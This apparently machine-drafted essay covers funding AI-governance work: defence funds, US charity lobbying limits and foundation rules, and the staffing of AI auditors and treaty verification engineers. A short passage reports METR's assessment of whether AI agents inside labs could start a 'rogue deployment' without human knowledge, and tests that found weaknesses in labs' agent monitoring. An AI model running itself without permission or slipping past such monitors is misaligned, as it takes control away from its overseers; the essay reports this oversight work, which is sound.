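Legal defence is fairly cheap if organisations share the cost. If 40 groups each have a 5 per cent chance of a $200,000 legal bill in a year, the average cost is $10,000 per group, or $400,000 in total. The Midas Project's trouble with insurers suggests that a charitable defence fund would fill a gap. But an attack on a shared funder could leave all 40 groups with bills at once, totalling $8 million, in the same month that the funder's lawyers advise it to stop making grants. The fund would be safer if the donor paid the full $8 million in advance and let someone else manage it.

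A donor could also promise a year's salary to anyone who loses a job after a public attack. For 100 people earning $150,000, each with a 3 per cent chance of needing it, that would cost about $450,000 a year. The promise would make a controversial job easier to accept for someone with a mortgage, though it would not repair anyone's reputation.

More donors would do the most to reduce dependence, but few existing AI safety funders are large. One fund in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gives grants of $5,000 to $200,000, so a group would need at least ten of its grants to raise $2 million. The fund began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so its money does little to reassure officials who distrust an organisation because of its ties to effective altruism. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has said that the movement's name carries "a lot of baggage", according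 to TNW. A conservative family foundation with no previous interest in AI could be much more useful, even if it gave only $500,000.

The largest new donors will probably be people with shares in Anthropic, and their money could make the charge of capture more convincing. OpenAI found it suspicious that its critics might have money from a competitor. If a group gets half its budget from Anthropic's employees and then criticises OpenAI, it does have a link to a competitor. Berger has said that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but that won't be enough to reassure someone who looks up the donors. TNW adds that if AI shares fall, the money for scrutinising AI companies will fall too.

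The same problem limits what a donor can achieve by expanding an existing programme. If Coefficient Giving paid for 70 new Horizon fellows a year instead of 35, Congress would get twice as much technical help, but a reporter could also list twice as many offices in another article about a billionaire's network. Publishing each fellow's funding would meet Skaggs's demand with almost no downside. Stretton's rule would have a bigger downside, because it would keep fellows away from the AI bills they know most about.

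An endowment would give an organisation more independence. A watchdog with ten staff at $250,000 each needs $2.5 million a year, which a $62.5 million fund could provide at a 4 per cent annual payout. That is slightly less than Epoch AI's recent three-year grant. Critics could still object to the source of the money, but they could not claim that next year's budget depends on pleasing the donor. The donor would have to accept that the watchdog might do poor work for decades, or publish a harsh report on a company in which the donor owns shares.

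## Legal limits on lobbying by charities and foundations

A donor who endows a watchdog usually sets it up as a charity, because gifts to charities are tax-deductible. Most American charities are exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which limits how much they can lobby. A funder with $10 million for AI policy may therefore be unable to pay for ten lobbyists. But lobbying has a much narrower meaning in tax law than in ordinary speech, and most governance work falls outside it.

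### What counts as lobbying

Direct lobbying targets lawmakers, while grassroots lobbying targets the public. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a message to legislators or their staff is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to an official outside the legislature counts if the official may help shape the legislation and the message's main purpose is to influence that legislation.

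Grassroots lobbying also requires a call to action, such as asking readers to contact a legislator, printing a legislator's phone number or naming the undecided members of a committee. A charity can send 10,000 people a newsletter that praises an AI bill and recommends passing it, and this isn't lobbying if the newsletter contains no call to action. Stricter rules apply to some paid advertising about well-known bills.

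Specific legislation includes proposals that nobody has introduced yet. A charity that tells Ohio legislators to copy New York's RAISE Act is lobbying even if Ohio has no such bill. Voters count as legislators when they decide a ballot measure, so urging them to vote for the measure is direct lobbying.

A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representative starts negotiating with the other countries. Before talks begin, a think tank could urge the State Department to seek an AI treaty with China without that being lobbying, but similar advice during the talks might be lobbying. Building and testing inspection equipment isn't lobbying at any stage.

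### Work that charities can do without limit

Advice to agencies on their rules is mostly unrestricted. The regulations give the example of an organisation that sends detailed proposed rules to the responsible agency after a state passes a law on day care, which isn't lobbying. An AI charity could likewise tell the Commerce Department how to write export controls on chips, or ask a member of Congress to write to the department about them. But asking Congress to pass the bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISSI would be lobbying.

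Charities can also publish nonpartisan analysis, which may support one side as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The charity can't send it only to people on one side of the issue. In another example, a study finds a pesticide extremely harmful, supports a Senate bill to ban it, and names undecided senators on the committee. The study is exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it told readers to write to those senators. A think tank could publish the same kind of study of an AI licensing bill and give it to every office in Congress.

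When a charity reuses a study in a lobbying campaign, the cost of the study may also count as lobbying. For example, a charity might spend $60,000 on a report that supports a bill, and two months later spend $30,000 mailing it to the public with a request to call their senators. The full $90,000 counts as grassroots lobbying if the charity wrote the report mainly for the campaign. But if it first distributed the report widely to universities and newspapers without the request, only the $30,000 counts.

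Technical advice doesn't count as lobbying when a committee or other government body asks for it in writing. An email from one senator's aide isn't enough, so a reply that takes a view on a bill is lobbying unless it falls under another exemption, such as the one for nonpartisan analysis. Testimony that a charity volunteers to a committee can also be lobbying. Advisers can often avoid this by getting a written request from the committee first.

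Embedded assessors, scorecard researchers and verification engineers rarely need to lobby. A campaigner who presses an AI company to change its own policies is not lobbying either, because no legislation is involved. Legislative advisers lobby for only part of their time. For example, an adviser who spends three days a week on research and agency rules and two days arguing for a bill is lobbying for 40 per cent of the week.

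### How much a charity can lobby

By default, a charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying is a "substantial part" of its activities. The IRS decides this from all the facts of the case, including money spent and the time of staff and volunteers. *Lobbying Activities of Tax-exempt Nonprofit Organizations*, a 1995 law journal article, found that neither the IRS nor the courts gave reliable guidance on what "substantial" means. According to MultiState, a company that tracks legislation and lobbying rules, people generally take "substantial" to mean 5 per cent or more.

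A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption and owe tax on all its income, plus a penalty of 5 per cent of its lobbying spending. Managers who agreed to the spending, knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result, can owe another 5 per cent between them.

Since 1976, section 501(h) has let most charities choose a numerical test instead. A charity opts in with a one-page form at any time during the tax year, and the choice stands until the charity revokes it. The test counts only spending, so volunteers' unpaid time does not count. Charities that opt in also get clearer, more detailed definitions of lobbying. According to the Treasury's 1990 explanation, published by Tax Notes, those definitions also apply to private foundations, but not to charities that stay under the default test.

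The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code* sets the yearly limit:

Lobbying limit = 20% of the first $500,000 of spending + 15% of the next $500,000 + 10% of the next $500,000 + 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million

Spending here means almost everything the charity pays for its mission, including administration and lobbying, but not certain fundraising costs. The charity can spend at most a quarter of the limit on grassroots lobbying.

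For a charity that spends $3 million a year, the four parts are $100,000, $75,000, $50,000 and $75,000. Its limit is therefore $300,000, of which at most $75,000 can go to grassroots lobbying.

| Yearly spending | Lobbying limit | Grassroots limit | Lobbying limit as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 20% |
| $1 million | $175,000 | $43,750 | 17.5% |
| $3 million | $300,000 | $75,000 | 10% |
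| $10 million | $650,000 | $162,500 | 6.5% |
| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 2% |

The cap takes effect at $17 million, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. Congress set these amounts in 1976 and has not raised them since, although prices have risen more than fivefold. A law-firm paper published in June by Political Law Briefing (2026) gives the same formula.

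Under the numerical test, charities that spend between $1.5 million and $17 million can use 5 per cent of their spending plus $150,000 for lobbying. A charity that spends $3 million could put $300,000 towards lobbying, compared with $150,000 under the informal 5 per cent threshold. The two limits are equal at $20 million, where 5 per cent of spending reaches the numerical test's $1 million cap. Very large charities may therefore prefer the default test, despite its vagueness.

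At the $250,000 per person assumed earlier, $300,000 pays for little more than one full-time lobbyist. It could instead cover the lobbying done by three advisers who each spend 40 per cent of their time on it. A $3 million charity has about 12 staff at that cost, so a quarter of them could be legislative advisers.

The formula favours small organisations. Six independent charities with $3 million each could spend a total of $1.8 million on lobbying, while one charity with $18 million could spend only $1 million. A donor can't avoid the cap by creating six charities with the same board. The law combines charities' spending if one charity's board members hold enough votes on another's board to control its decisions on legislation, or if one charity's governing documents bind it to the other's decisions.

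#### What happens when a charity exceeds the limit

Under the numerical test, a charity that overspends pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess. If it exceeds both the overall and the grassroots limits, the tax applies to the larger excess. The $3 million charity would owe $10,000 if it spent $340,000 on direct lobbying.

A charity subject to yearly dollar limits on lobbying loses its tax exemption only if its lobbying over a four-year period exceeds the total limit for those years by more than half. FindLaw reproduces a worked example from the regulations in which a charity exceeds its yearly limit in three years out of four and spends $420,000 on lobbying against combined limits of $355,000. The charity would owe $16,250 in tax but keep its exemption, because its lobbying did not exceed $532,500.

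### What foundations can fund

The rules for private foundations are much stricter. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying by private foundations*, a foundation pays a 20 per cent tax on any amount it spends on lobbying. Managers who knowingly agree to the spending can owe a further 5 per cent. Foundations can't treat the tax as a fee for lobbying, because they owe a much larger tax if they don't correct the spending.

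Foundations can still support charities that lobby. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) allows a foundation to give a general support grant to a public charity, meaning one that isn't a private foundation, as long as the grant isn't earmarked for lobbying. The charity may later spend the grant on lobbying without the foundation owing tax. An oral agreement about how the charity will use the money counts as an earmark.

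A foundation can also fund a specific project that includes some lobbying, as long as its grant does not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. For example, if a project costs $200,000, including $20,000 the charity plans to spend on lobbying, a foundation can give up to $180,000. If it gives the full $200,000, the extra $20,000 is taxable. The limit applies to each foundation separately, so two foundations could give $100,000 each and cover the whole project without owing tax.

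The foundation can rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures. In one of the regulations' examples, a charity says it will spend half of a $100,000 yearly project budget on lobbying but spends $90,000. If the foundation learns this and still pays its next $40,000 instalment, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, the foundation owes tax on $30,000 of that instalment.

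The ban on earmarking makes active grantmaking difficult. Suppose a foundation notices that nobody is lobbying for a bill on AI testing, finds a suitable founder, and offers her new charity $1 million to lobby for it. The agreement to lobby makes at least part of the grant taxable. The foundation could give general support to a charity that already works on AI testing, but the charity would have to be free to decide whether to lobby. So foundations can help sustain lobbying that charities choose to do, but they can't commission it to fill a gap.

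### The ban on election campaigning

Charities can't support or oppose candidates for public office at all. An AI charity can criticise the RAISE Act's opponents on the merits, but it can't answer Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores by asking people to vote for him. Its employees can campaign for him in their own time, as private citizens.

The IRS investigated 205 charities for alleged political campaigning in fiscal years 2010 to 2017, about 26 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement of Prohibition on Political Campaign* (2026). That is a tiny share of American charities, but a small AI group might not survive losing its tax exemption.

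Two churches and the government jointly asked a federal court in Texas to stop the IRS from enforcing the ban against those churches. The court dismissed the case in March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, and the plaintiffs have appealed. The Treasury is planning new guidance, but it is for religious organisations (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury and IRS to Provide Guidance to Religious Organizations*, 2026), so AI charities have no reason to expect looser rules from it.

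The courts are also unlikely to strike down the lobbying limits. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the limits don't violate free speech. The court reasoned that Congress had only declined to subsidise the charity's lobbying through tax breaks, and hadn't stopped it from speaking.

### Organisations that can lobby without limit

Section 501(c)(4) of the tax code covers "social welfare" organisations. They can lobby without limit for their purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). They can also do some election campaigning, as long as it isn't their main activity, but they may owe tax on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* explains that they have to report large donors to the IRS, but the public generally can't see the names.

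Donors can't deduct gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations, so each dollar they give costs them a full dollar. Before 2026, a donor in the top tax bracket saved 37 cents in tax for each dollar given to a charity, so the dollar cost 63 cents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*, a tax law passed in July 2025 reduced the saving to 35 cents from 2026 onwards, so the dollar now costs 65 cents.

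Under the same law, a person cannot deduct the first part of their yearly giving, up to 0.5 per cent of income, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025). In an example in the Journal of Accountancy's *How OBBBA alters charitable deduction strategies for 2025 and 2026* (2025), a donor with an income of $1 million gives $100,000 to charity and saves $33,250 in tax, so the gift costs $66,750. Putting $100,000 into unlimited lobbying would cost this donor the full $100,000, about 50 per cent more.

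#### Gifts of shares

Employees of AI companies will often give shares rather than cash. Hackney, a tax law professor, noted in Senate testimony that people who give away shares that have risen in value generally don't owe tax on the gain. Donors do owe that tax if they give the shares to a political organisation such as a super PAC.

Suppose an Anthropic employee owns shares worth $1 million that cost her almost nothing. If she sold them, she would keep about $762,000 after federal tax at 23.8 per cent, so giving them to a 501(c)(4) organisation costs her that amount. Giving them to a charity instead costs her about $412,000, because a full deduction saves her roughly another $350,000.

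Donors can deduct gifts only up to a certain share of their income, and can carry unused deductions forward for only five years. A founder who gives away billions in shares may reach that limit quickly. Gifts beyond it bring no deduction, so giving to a 501(c)(4) organisation may cost the founder no more than giving to a charity.

For ordinary employees, losing a company match could matter more than losing the tax deduction. Anthropic's expected matching gifts come to about $2.30 for each dollar employees have pledged. If the match covers only gifts to charities, as company schemes often do, an employee who gives $100,000 to a lobbying organisation gives up the deduction and about $230,000 in matching money.

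#### Pairs of organisations

Many American advocacy groups combine a charity for research and public education with a separate 501(c)(4) organisation for lobbying. In AI policy, the Center for AI Safety is a charity with a sister Action Fund that lobbies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying organisation, has a sister charity called the Center for Responsible Innovation.

The two organisations can share staff and an office if each pays its share. If an adviser costs $250,000 a year and spends 40 per cent of her time lobbying, the charity pays $150,000 and the 501(c)(4) organisation pays $100,000. She has to record her hours, because the charity can't pay for lobbying beyond its own limit.

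A second organisation needs its own bank account, books and tax return, and usually its own board meetings. Suppose this costs $50,000 a year. That would add 50 per cent to the cost of a $100,000 lobbying programme, but only 5 per cent to that of a $1 million programme. A small charity that needs just one part-time lobbyist would do better to use its own lobbying allowance. A second organisation makes more sense for a group that wants several full-time lobbyists or plans to take part in elections.

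### Why money already given is hard to move

Someone who gave $100 million to her own foundation in 2024 no longer owns that money. She probably got a tax deduction for it, and the foundation has to use it for charitable purposes. The foundation can pay a 501(c)(4) organisation for research or public education if it restricts the grant to that work and monitors the spending closely. If it gives the organisation money for lobbying, it owes tax.

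Donor-advised funds are similarly restricted. The charity that runs the account owns the money, and donors can only recommend where it goes. They can recommend general support for a charity that lobbies within its limit. But a payment to a 501(c)(4) organisation for lobbying would be taxable, and the charities that run these accounts generally refuse to make one.

Anthropic employees who might later want to pay for unlimited lobbying should decide how much to keep out before they move their shares into such a fund. If an employee with $5 million to give holds back $500,000, she loses up to $175,000 in tax savings, plus any company match. But if she puts in all $5 million, she can't take $500,000 back later to lobby on an important bill.

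### England and Wales

Charities in England and Wales can campaign to change the law if this supports their charitable purposes. The law sets no fixed limit on their campaign spending, but political campaigning can't become a charity's only activity, and an organisation set up mainly to change a law can't be a charity. As in the United States, charities can't support a party or candidate, and election law adds further rules on campaign spending. A London research charity with a £3 million budget could spend £1 million on a year's campaign for a British AI bill, far above the limit for a similar American charity under the numerical test. Its trustees would have to judge how much campaigning was too much, which could lead cautious trustees to stop sooner than the law requires.

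### Law or excessive caution?

American law allows charities to employ many more advocates than one full-time lobbyist each. The 49 non-technical organisations in McAleese's count have about ten people each, so at $250,000 per person each would spend around $2.5 million a year. A charity of that size could spend about $275,000 a year on lobbying. If half of the 49 are American charities that can use the numerical test, together they could spend about $6.7 million, enough for about 27 full-time lobbyists or more than 65 advisers who spend 40 per cent of their time lobbying. The true figure would be lower if a few organisations are much larger than the rest, because the formula allows larger charities to spend a smaller share of their budgets on lobbying.

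Only a quarter of the $6.7 million, or about $1.7 million, could go to grassroots lobbying, which asks the public to contact legislators. This would pay for fewer than seven full-time campaigners and leave nothing for advertising. A mass movement for an AI bill therefore needs money from outside the charity system or a large number of volunteers.

Some charities lobby less than the law permits. The default test encourages this, because the threshold is unclear and the penalty could end the organisation. A director who has never heard of the numerical test may tell her staff not to discuss bills with legislators at all. She may also ban work that isn't lobbying, such as commenting on an agency's rules. A few hours with a specialist lawyer could solve both problems, and a funder could buy that advice for every AI policy charity in the country for less than the cost of one adviser.

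Foundations can cause the same problem through their grant agreements. Suppose a $3 million charity gets $2.9 million from foundations that forbid using their money for lobbying. It has only $100,000 for lobbying, although its legal limit is $300,000. Tax law doesn't require such a ban on general support grants to public charities, so the foundations could triple the charity's lobbying budget by dropping the ban, without giving more money.

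The law has a stronger effect on full-time lobbyists and election work, where it determines who can fund the work. A 501(c)(4) organisation with ten lobbyists would cost about $2.5 million a year. Because gifts to it would not be deductible, donors in the top bracket would also lose up to $875,000 a year in tax savings. Someone with $50 million in shares who cares about AI laws could afford this, but the money would be almost impossible to raise from foundations and donor-advised funds. The donor would also have to find ten people with political experience, and employers in the field already say they lack such people.

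Public records could show how much of the shortfall in hiring comes from caution rather than the law. Charities must report their lobbying to the IRS on a public form, along with the spending that determines their limit. If most AI policy charities are close to their limits, the law is holding back their hiring. If they typically use a tenth of what they are allowed, raising the $1 million cap would not help them, and donors should look instead at their grant agreements, their legal advice and how long their advisory posts stay vacant.

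## Two hard-to-staff roles: AI auditors and treaty verification engineers

Auditing an AI company or building inspection equipment for a treaty involves no lobbying, so charities can pay for either without limit. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* listed both among the projects Coefficient Giving wanted somebody to start. Both roles are still hard to staff because a recruit has to get past several barriers in a row.

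### What an AI auditor checks

An AI auditor checks whether a company keeps its safety promises, while an evaluator tests what its models can do. Suppose a company has promised to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and to do so before its own staff use the model widely. The auditor has to find out whether the tests took place, whether they could have revealed the danger, and whether managers acted on the results. An experienced accountant or compliance lawyer could check the records and interview the managers, but judging the quality of the tests takes someone who has designed similar ones.

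METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an example of the more technical work. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the companies' safeguards).

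Even skilled evaluators can't certify that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results are very hard to apply outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. An auditor can show that a company's testing was poor, but there are no uniform rules for what counts as good testing.

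### Where the demand comes from

Illinois passed the first American law that requires these audits, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). According to Cooley (2026), the requirement applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins, California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

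The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the company publishes. Donors could not buy auditors this right. The company can still make auditors read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes. It also chooses and pays the auditor, though it can't make the payment depend on the result. DLA Piper (2026) found that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so officials may struggle to spot a lenient audit.

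The act's standard for expertise is also fairly easy to meet. Auditors need experience of "employing or contracting with" specialists in the safety of advanced models, so a large accounting firm might qualify with a few contractors. That would help companies meet the deadline, but some auditors might then check the paperwork carefully while barely examining the testing. The technology trade group CCIA argued that no credible system of independent auditors existed yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). CCIA represents the industry, but the small number of specialist organisations supports its point.

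California's new laws mostly concern who may audit AI. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, sets out how independent organisations can check AI models against state law.

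Voluntary promises led to work inside the companies sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Later that month, executives of six technology companies signed a White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

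As a rough estimate, if the Illinois act covers six developers and each audit takes eight people half a year, the audits would need the equivalent of 24 full-time staff. A permanent team of six at each company would add another 36.

### Who can do it now

METR has the deepest access. Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

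OpenAI's first four agreements are narrower. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors can't see the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An Illinois auditor will have to do something close to that check, so the agreements are useful training for a somewhat different job.

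Accenture, a large consulting firm, has far more staff, but it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

| Organisation | Work agreed in 2026 | Main limit | Reported by |
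|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Six staff inside Anthropic | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Reuters |
| Apollo Research | Six people at OpenAI for four months | Restrictions on publishing what employees say | Zvi |
| Transluce | Six-week review of OpenAI's safety tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models | Zvi |
| Goodfire | Study of the inner workings of OpenAI's models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers | Zvi |
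| SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic risk report | Needs approval to publish | Reuters |
| Faculty, owned by Accenture | Model testing for Anthropic | Anthropic pays for the work | Tom's Guide |

These teams are tiny compared with the companies they examine. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. But METR can't easily send many more. It had around 35 employees, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and its chief executive Beth Barnes said the problem was talent rather than money.

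METR's finances support Barnes's claim, though she was recruiting when she made it. METR offered salaries of up to $503,000 and had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. At $500,000 per employee a year, that would pay all 35 employees for four years, excluding computing costs.

### From a grant to an auditor's first day

If a donor gave $10 million to a new auditing nonprofit, the money could pay for 20 people for two years, but the founder would have trouble finding 20 who can judge both a model and a company. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies called the estimate too low, and xAI didn't comment. If one in 20 of the 373 were willing to leave in a given year, about 19 people would be available, and existing evaluators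 would want to hire them too.

Many potential auditors will own shares in the company they know best. The Illinois text forbids a financial interest between the company and its auditor, and Anthropic says its evaluators must hold no shares in it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Most Anthropic shareholders will be free to sell by mid-May 2027, well before the first Illinois audits. A donor can also lawfully compensate a recruit for the expected loss from selling, because the ban on outside pay covers federal employees, not nonprofit staff. The payment should be a fixed sum, because if it rose with the share price, the auditor would still gain from a favourable report.

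Pay is a harder problem, since METR's top salary is about twice the federal ceiling but the best-paid researchers at AI companies earn several times more. Access to the newest systems also draws people to the companies. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) suggests that this access may tempt outside experts even more than money, because they can't study those systems from outside. Giving auditors employee-level access could therefore make their jobs easier to fill and improve the audits.

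New organisations may have to earn that access gradually. In an exercise published in March, METR tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, partly to work out how to embed outside evaluators (METR 2026). By October, METR had six people inside the company. METR also lists a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood found several new weaknesses (METR 2026). A new nonprofit could start with two people on a similar short assignment, which would cost little but take time.

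Secrecy increases the number of people needed. According to Clubic, METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. If every company requires this separation, six companies need six teams, rather than one larger team whose rarest specialists could work with all six.

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they say to auditors.

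Auditors may also be unable to publish all of their analysis. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that the company's recent progress was roughly twice as fast as before. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's staff were skilled and had excellent access, but outsiders still couldn't check an important part of the argument.

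### Which barrier stops auditors

The number of working auditors is set by whichever is scarcest: posts that donors or companies will fund, places that companies open to outsiders, or qualified people.

In an invented example, there is money for 100 posts, but companies have opened only 24 places. Of 200 skilled people, 30 per cent would accept the pay, and 60 per cent of those have no conflict of interest, which leaves 36 candidates. The Illinois audits add 24 places, bringing the total to 48. Higher pay raises the share willing to take the job from 30 to 45 per cent.

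| Change | Places | People | Auditors at work | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 36 | 24 | Access |
| Funding for 200 posts instead of 100 | 24 | 36 | 24 | Access |
| Higher pay only | 24 | 54 | 24 | Access |
| Illinois audits only | 48 | 36 | 36 | People |
| Illinois audits and higher pay | 48 | 54 | 48 | Access |
| Illinois audits, and 90 per cent free of conflicts | 48 | 54 | 48 | Access |

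In this example, higher pay adds no auditors until the law opens more places, and then it adds 12. In late 2026, the main limit on auditing probably differs between companies. At Anthropic it seems to be a shortage of auditors, since METR has broad access there and says it can't hire enough researchers. Access seems to be the bigger limit at OpenAI, which agreed to a narrower assessment than METR had asked for.

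The Illinois law can create positions but can't train people to fill them. January 2028 is less than 14 months after OpenAI signed its four agreements. A security engineer who retrained for six months and then worked under an experienced evaluator for another six could be ready by then. A recent graduate who began in late 2026 would become senior in late 2030, if that takes the four years assumed earlier. Experienced evaluators also do fewer assessments while they are training others.

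Federally funded research centres could supply some of the missing people. According to the memo published by FAS, AI developers can't control these centres' income, which removes one conflict of interest. But the centres' agreements with the federal government restrict outside work, so they may not be free to audit companies for Illinois.

### What a verification engineer builds

Auditors can at least rely on a company's consent or a state's courts, but verification engineers have to produce evidence that two rival governments will both believe, even if one of them is trying to cheat.

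Take an agreement that forbids either country to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations unless inspectors have approved it. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 30,000 chips would reach the limit in about 96 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

Inspectors would therefore need to know where large groups of chips are and what they are being used for. Counting chips isn't enough, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Chips that train a large model together exchange a lot of data, so one approach is to put meters on the cables between them. Another is to have each chip keep a secure record of its work. The equipment has to detect forbidden training without exposing the model or customers' data.

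Inspectors can check a sample of the chips:

Chance of finding a violation = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of a country's chips are breaking the rules, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. This works only if the country has declared all its chips and the test detects every violation. Chips in a secret data centre would never be in the sample, so inspectors also need satellite images, records of chip sales or informants.

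Each government would also distrust the other's equipment. Chinese officials might think an American meter was built to steal secrets, and American officials might think a Chinese one was built to hide training. The two sides could agree on a design, build a batch of meters, and each take some apart before the rest are installed. Engineers would have to make the design simple enough for both sides to check but hard to tamper with.

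### Why verification teams are hard to build

Hardly anyone understands all three of chip security, AI training and negotiations, so a donor would do better to fund a team that covers them. For example, 25 people for three years at $400,000 each a year would cost $30 million. For a rough comparison, the FAS memo estimates that classified model testing, a related job, would cost $20 million to $50 million a year to run after the first year. Large AI funders could afford either amount.

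The team could design and test meters in an ordinary data centre without security clearances, but some members would need clearances to learn which methods of cheating American intelligence agencies expect. Getting a clearance takes about eight months and usually requires a government contract. No agency has to buy treaty equipment while there is no treaty, so the lack of a customer also makes clearances hard to get.

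The team would need Chinese engineers too, because Chinese officials are more likely to trust equipment that their own experts helped design. But regular contact with those engineers could delay an American's security clearance, and sharing some chip technology might require an export licence. Splitting the work between two teams could reduce the problem. An open team would develop the design with foreign colleagues, and a separate cleared team would try to defeat it. This would require more people, and the cleared team would have to explain some weaknesses without revealing how it knew about them.

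Donors have helped with this kind of work before. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental charity, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near each country's main nuclear test site. American scientists had equipment running in Kazakhstan that summer, although no treaty banned underground tests. The sensors measured ground shaking, which reveals far less than a meter inside an AI data centre would. Still, private money can pay for cooperation before governments reach an agreement, if both governments allow it.

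Governments can also pay for verification technology before a treaty exists. From 1976, an international group of government experts developed and tested a network for detecting nuclear explosions, 20 years before countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An agency that enforces export controls might similarly pay for a way to check where AI chips are. But the equipment would be designed to serve one government, and the other party to a treaty might refuse to rely on it.

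### Which barrier stops verification engineers

If a donor provides the $30 million, the first barrier is the supply of engineers, which the donor can ease by offering good pay and a guarantee of several years' work. The team can then build a prototype, but it still won't know whether China would accept the device or whether the device would survive the attacks that intelligence agencies expect. Doubling the team would produce better prototypes but wouldn't answer either question.

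If an American agency sponsors clearances, the team can test the device against classified threats, but the lack of foreign partners then limits its progress. If Chinese engineers join as well, the two groups can agree on a design, but nobody can install the device in data centres across both countries until the governments order it, and a donor can't issue that order however much money it has.

A treaty would remove that barrier and immediately create demand for far more people. Suppose it covers 100 data centres and requires five specialists for each, or 500 in total. If the field has 20 specialists when the treaty is signed and can double every year through training, it will reach 500 in about 4.6 years. If donors have already built the field up to 80, it will get there in about 2.6 years. Paying for the extra 60 people before the treaty would therefore save two years, even if most of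 their early prototypes were never used.
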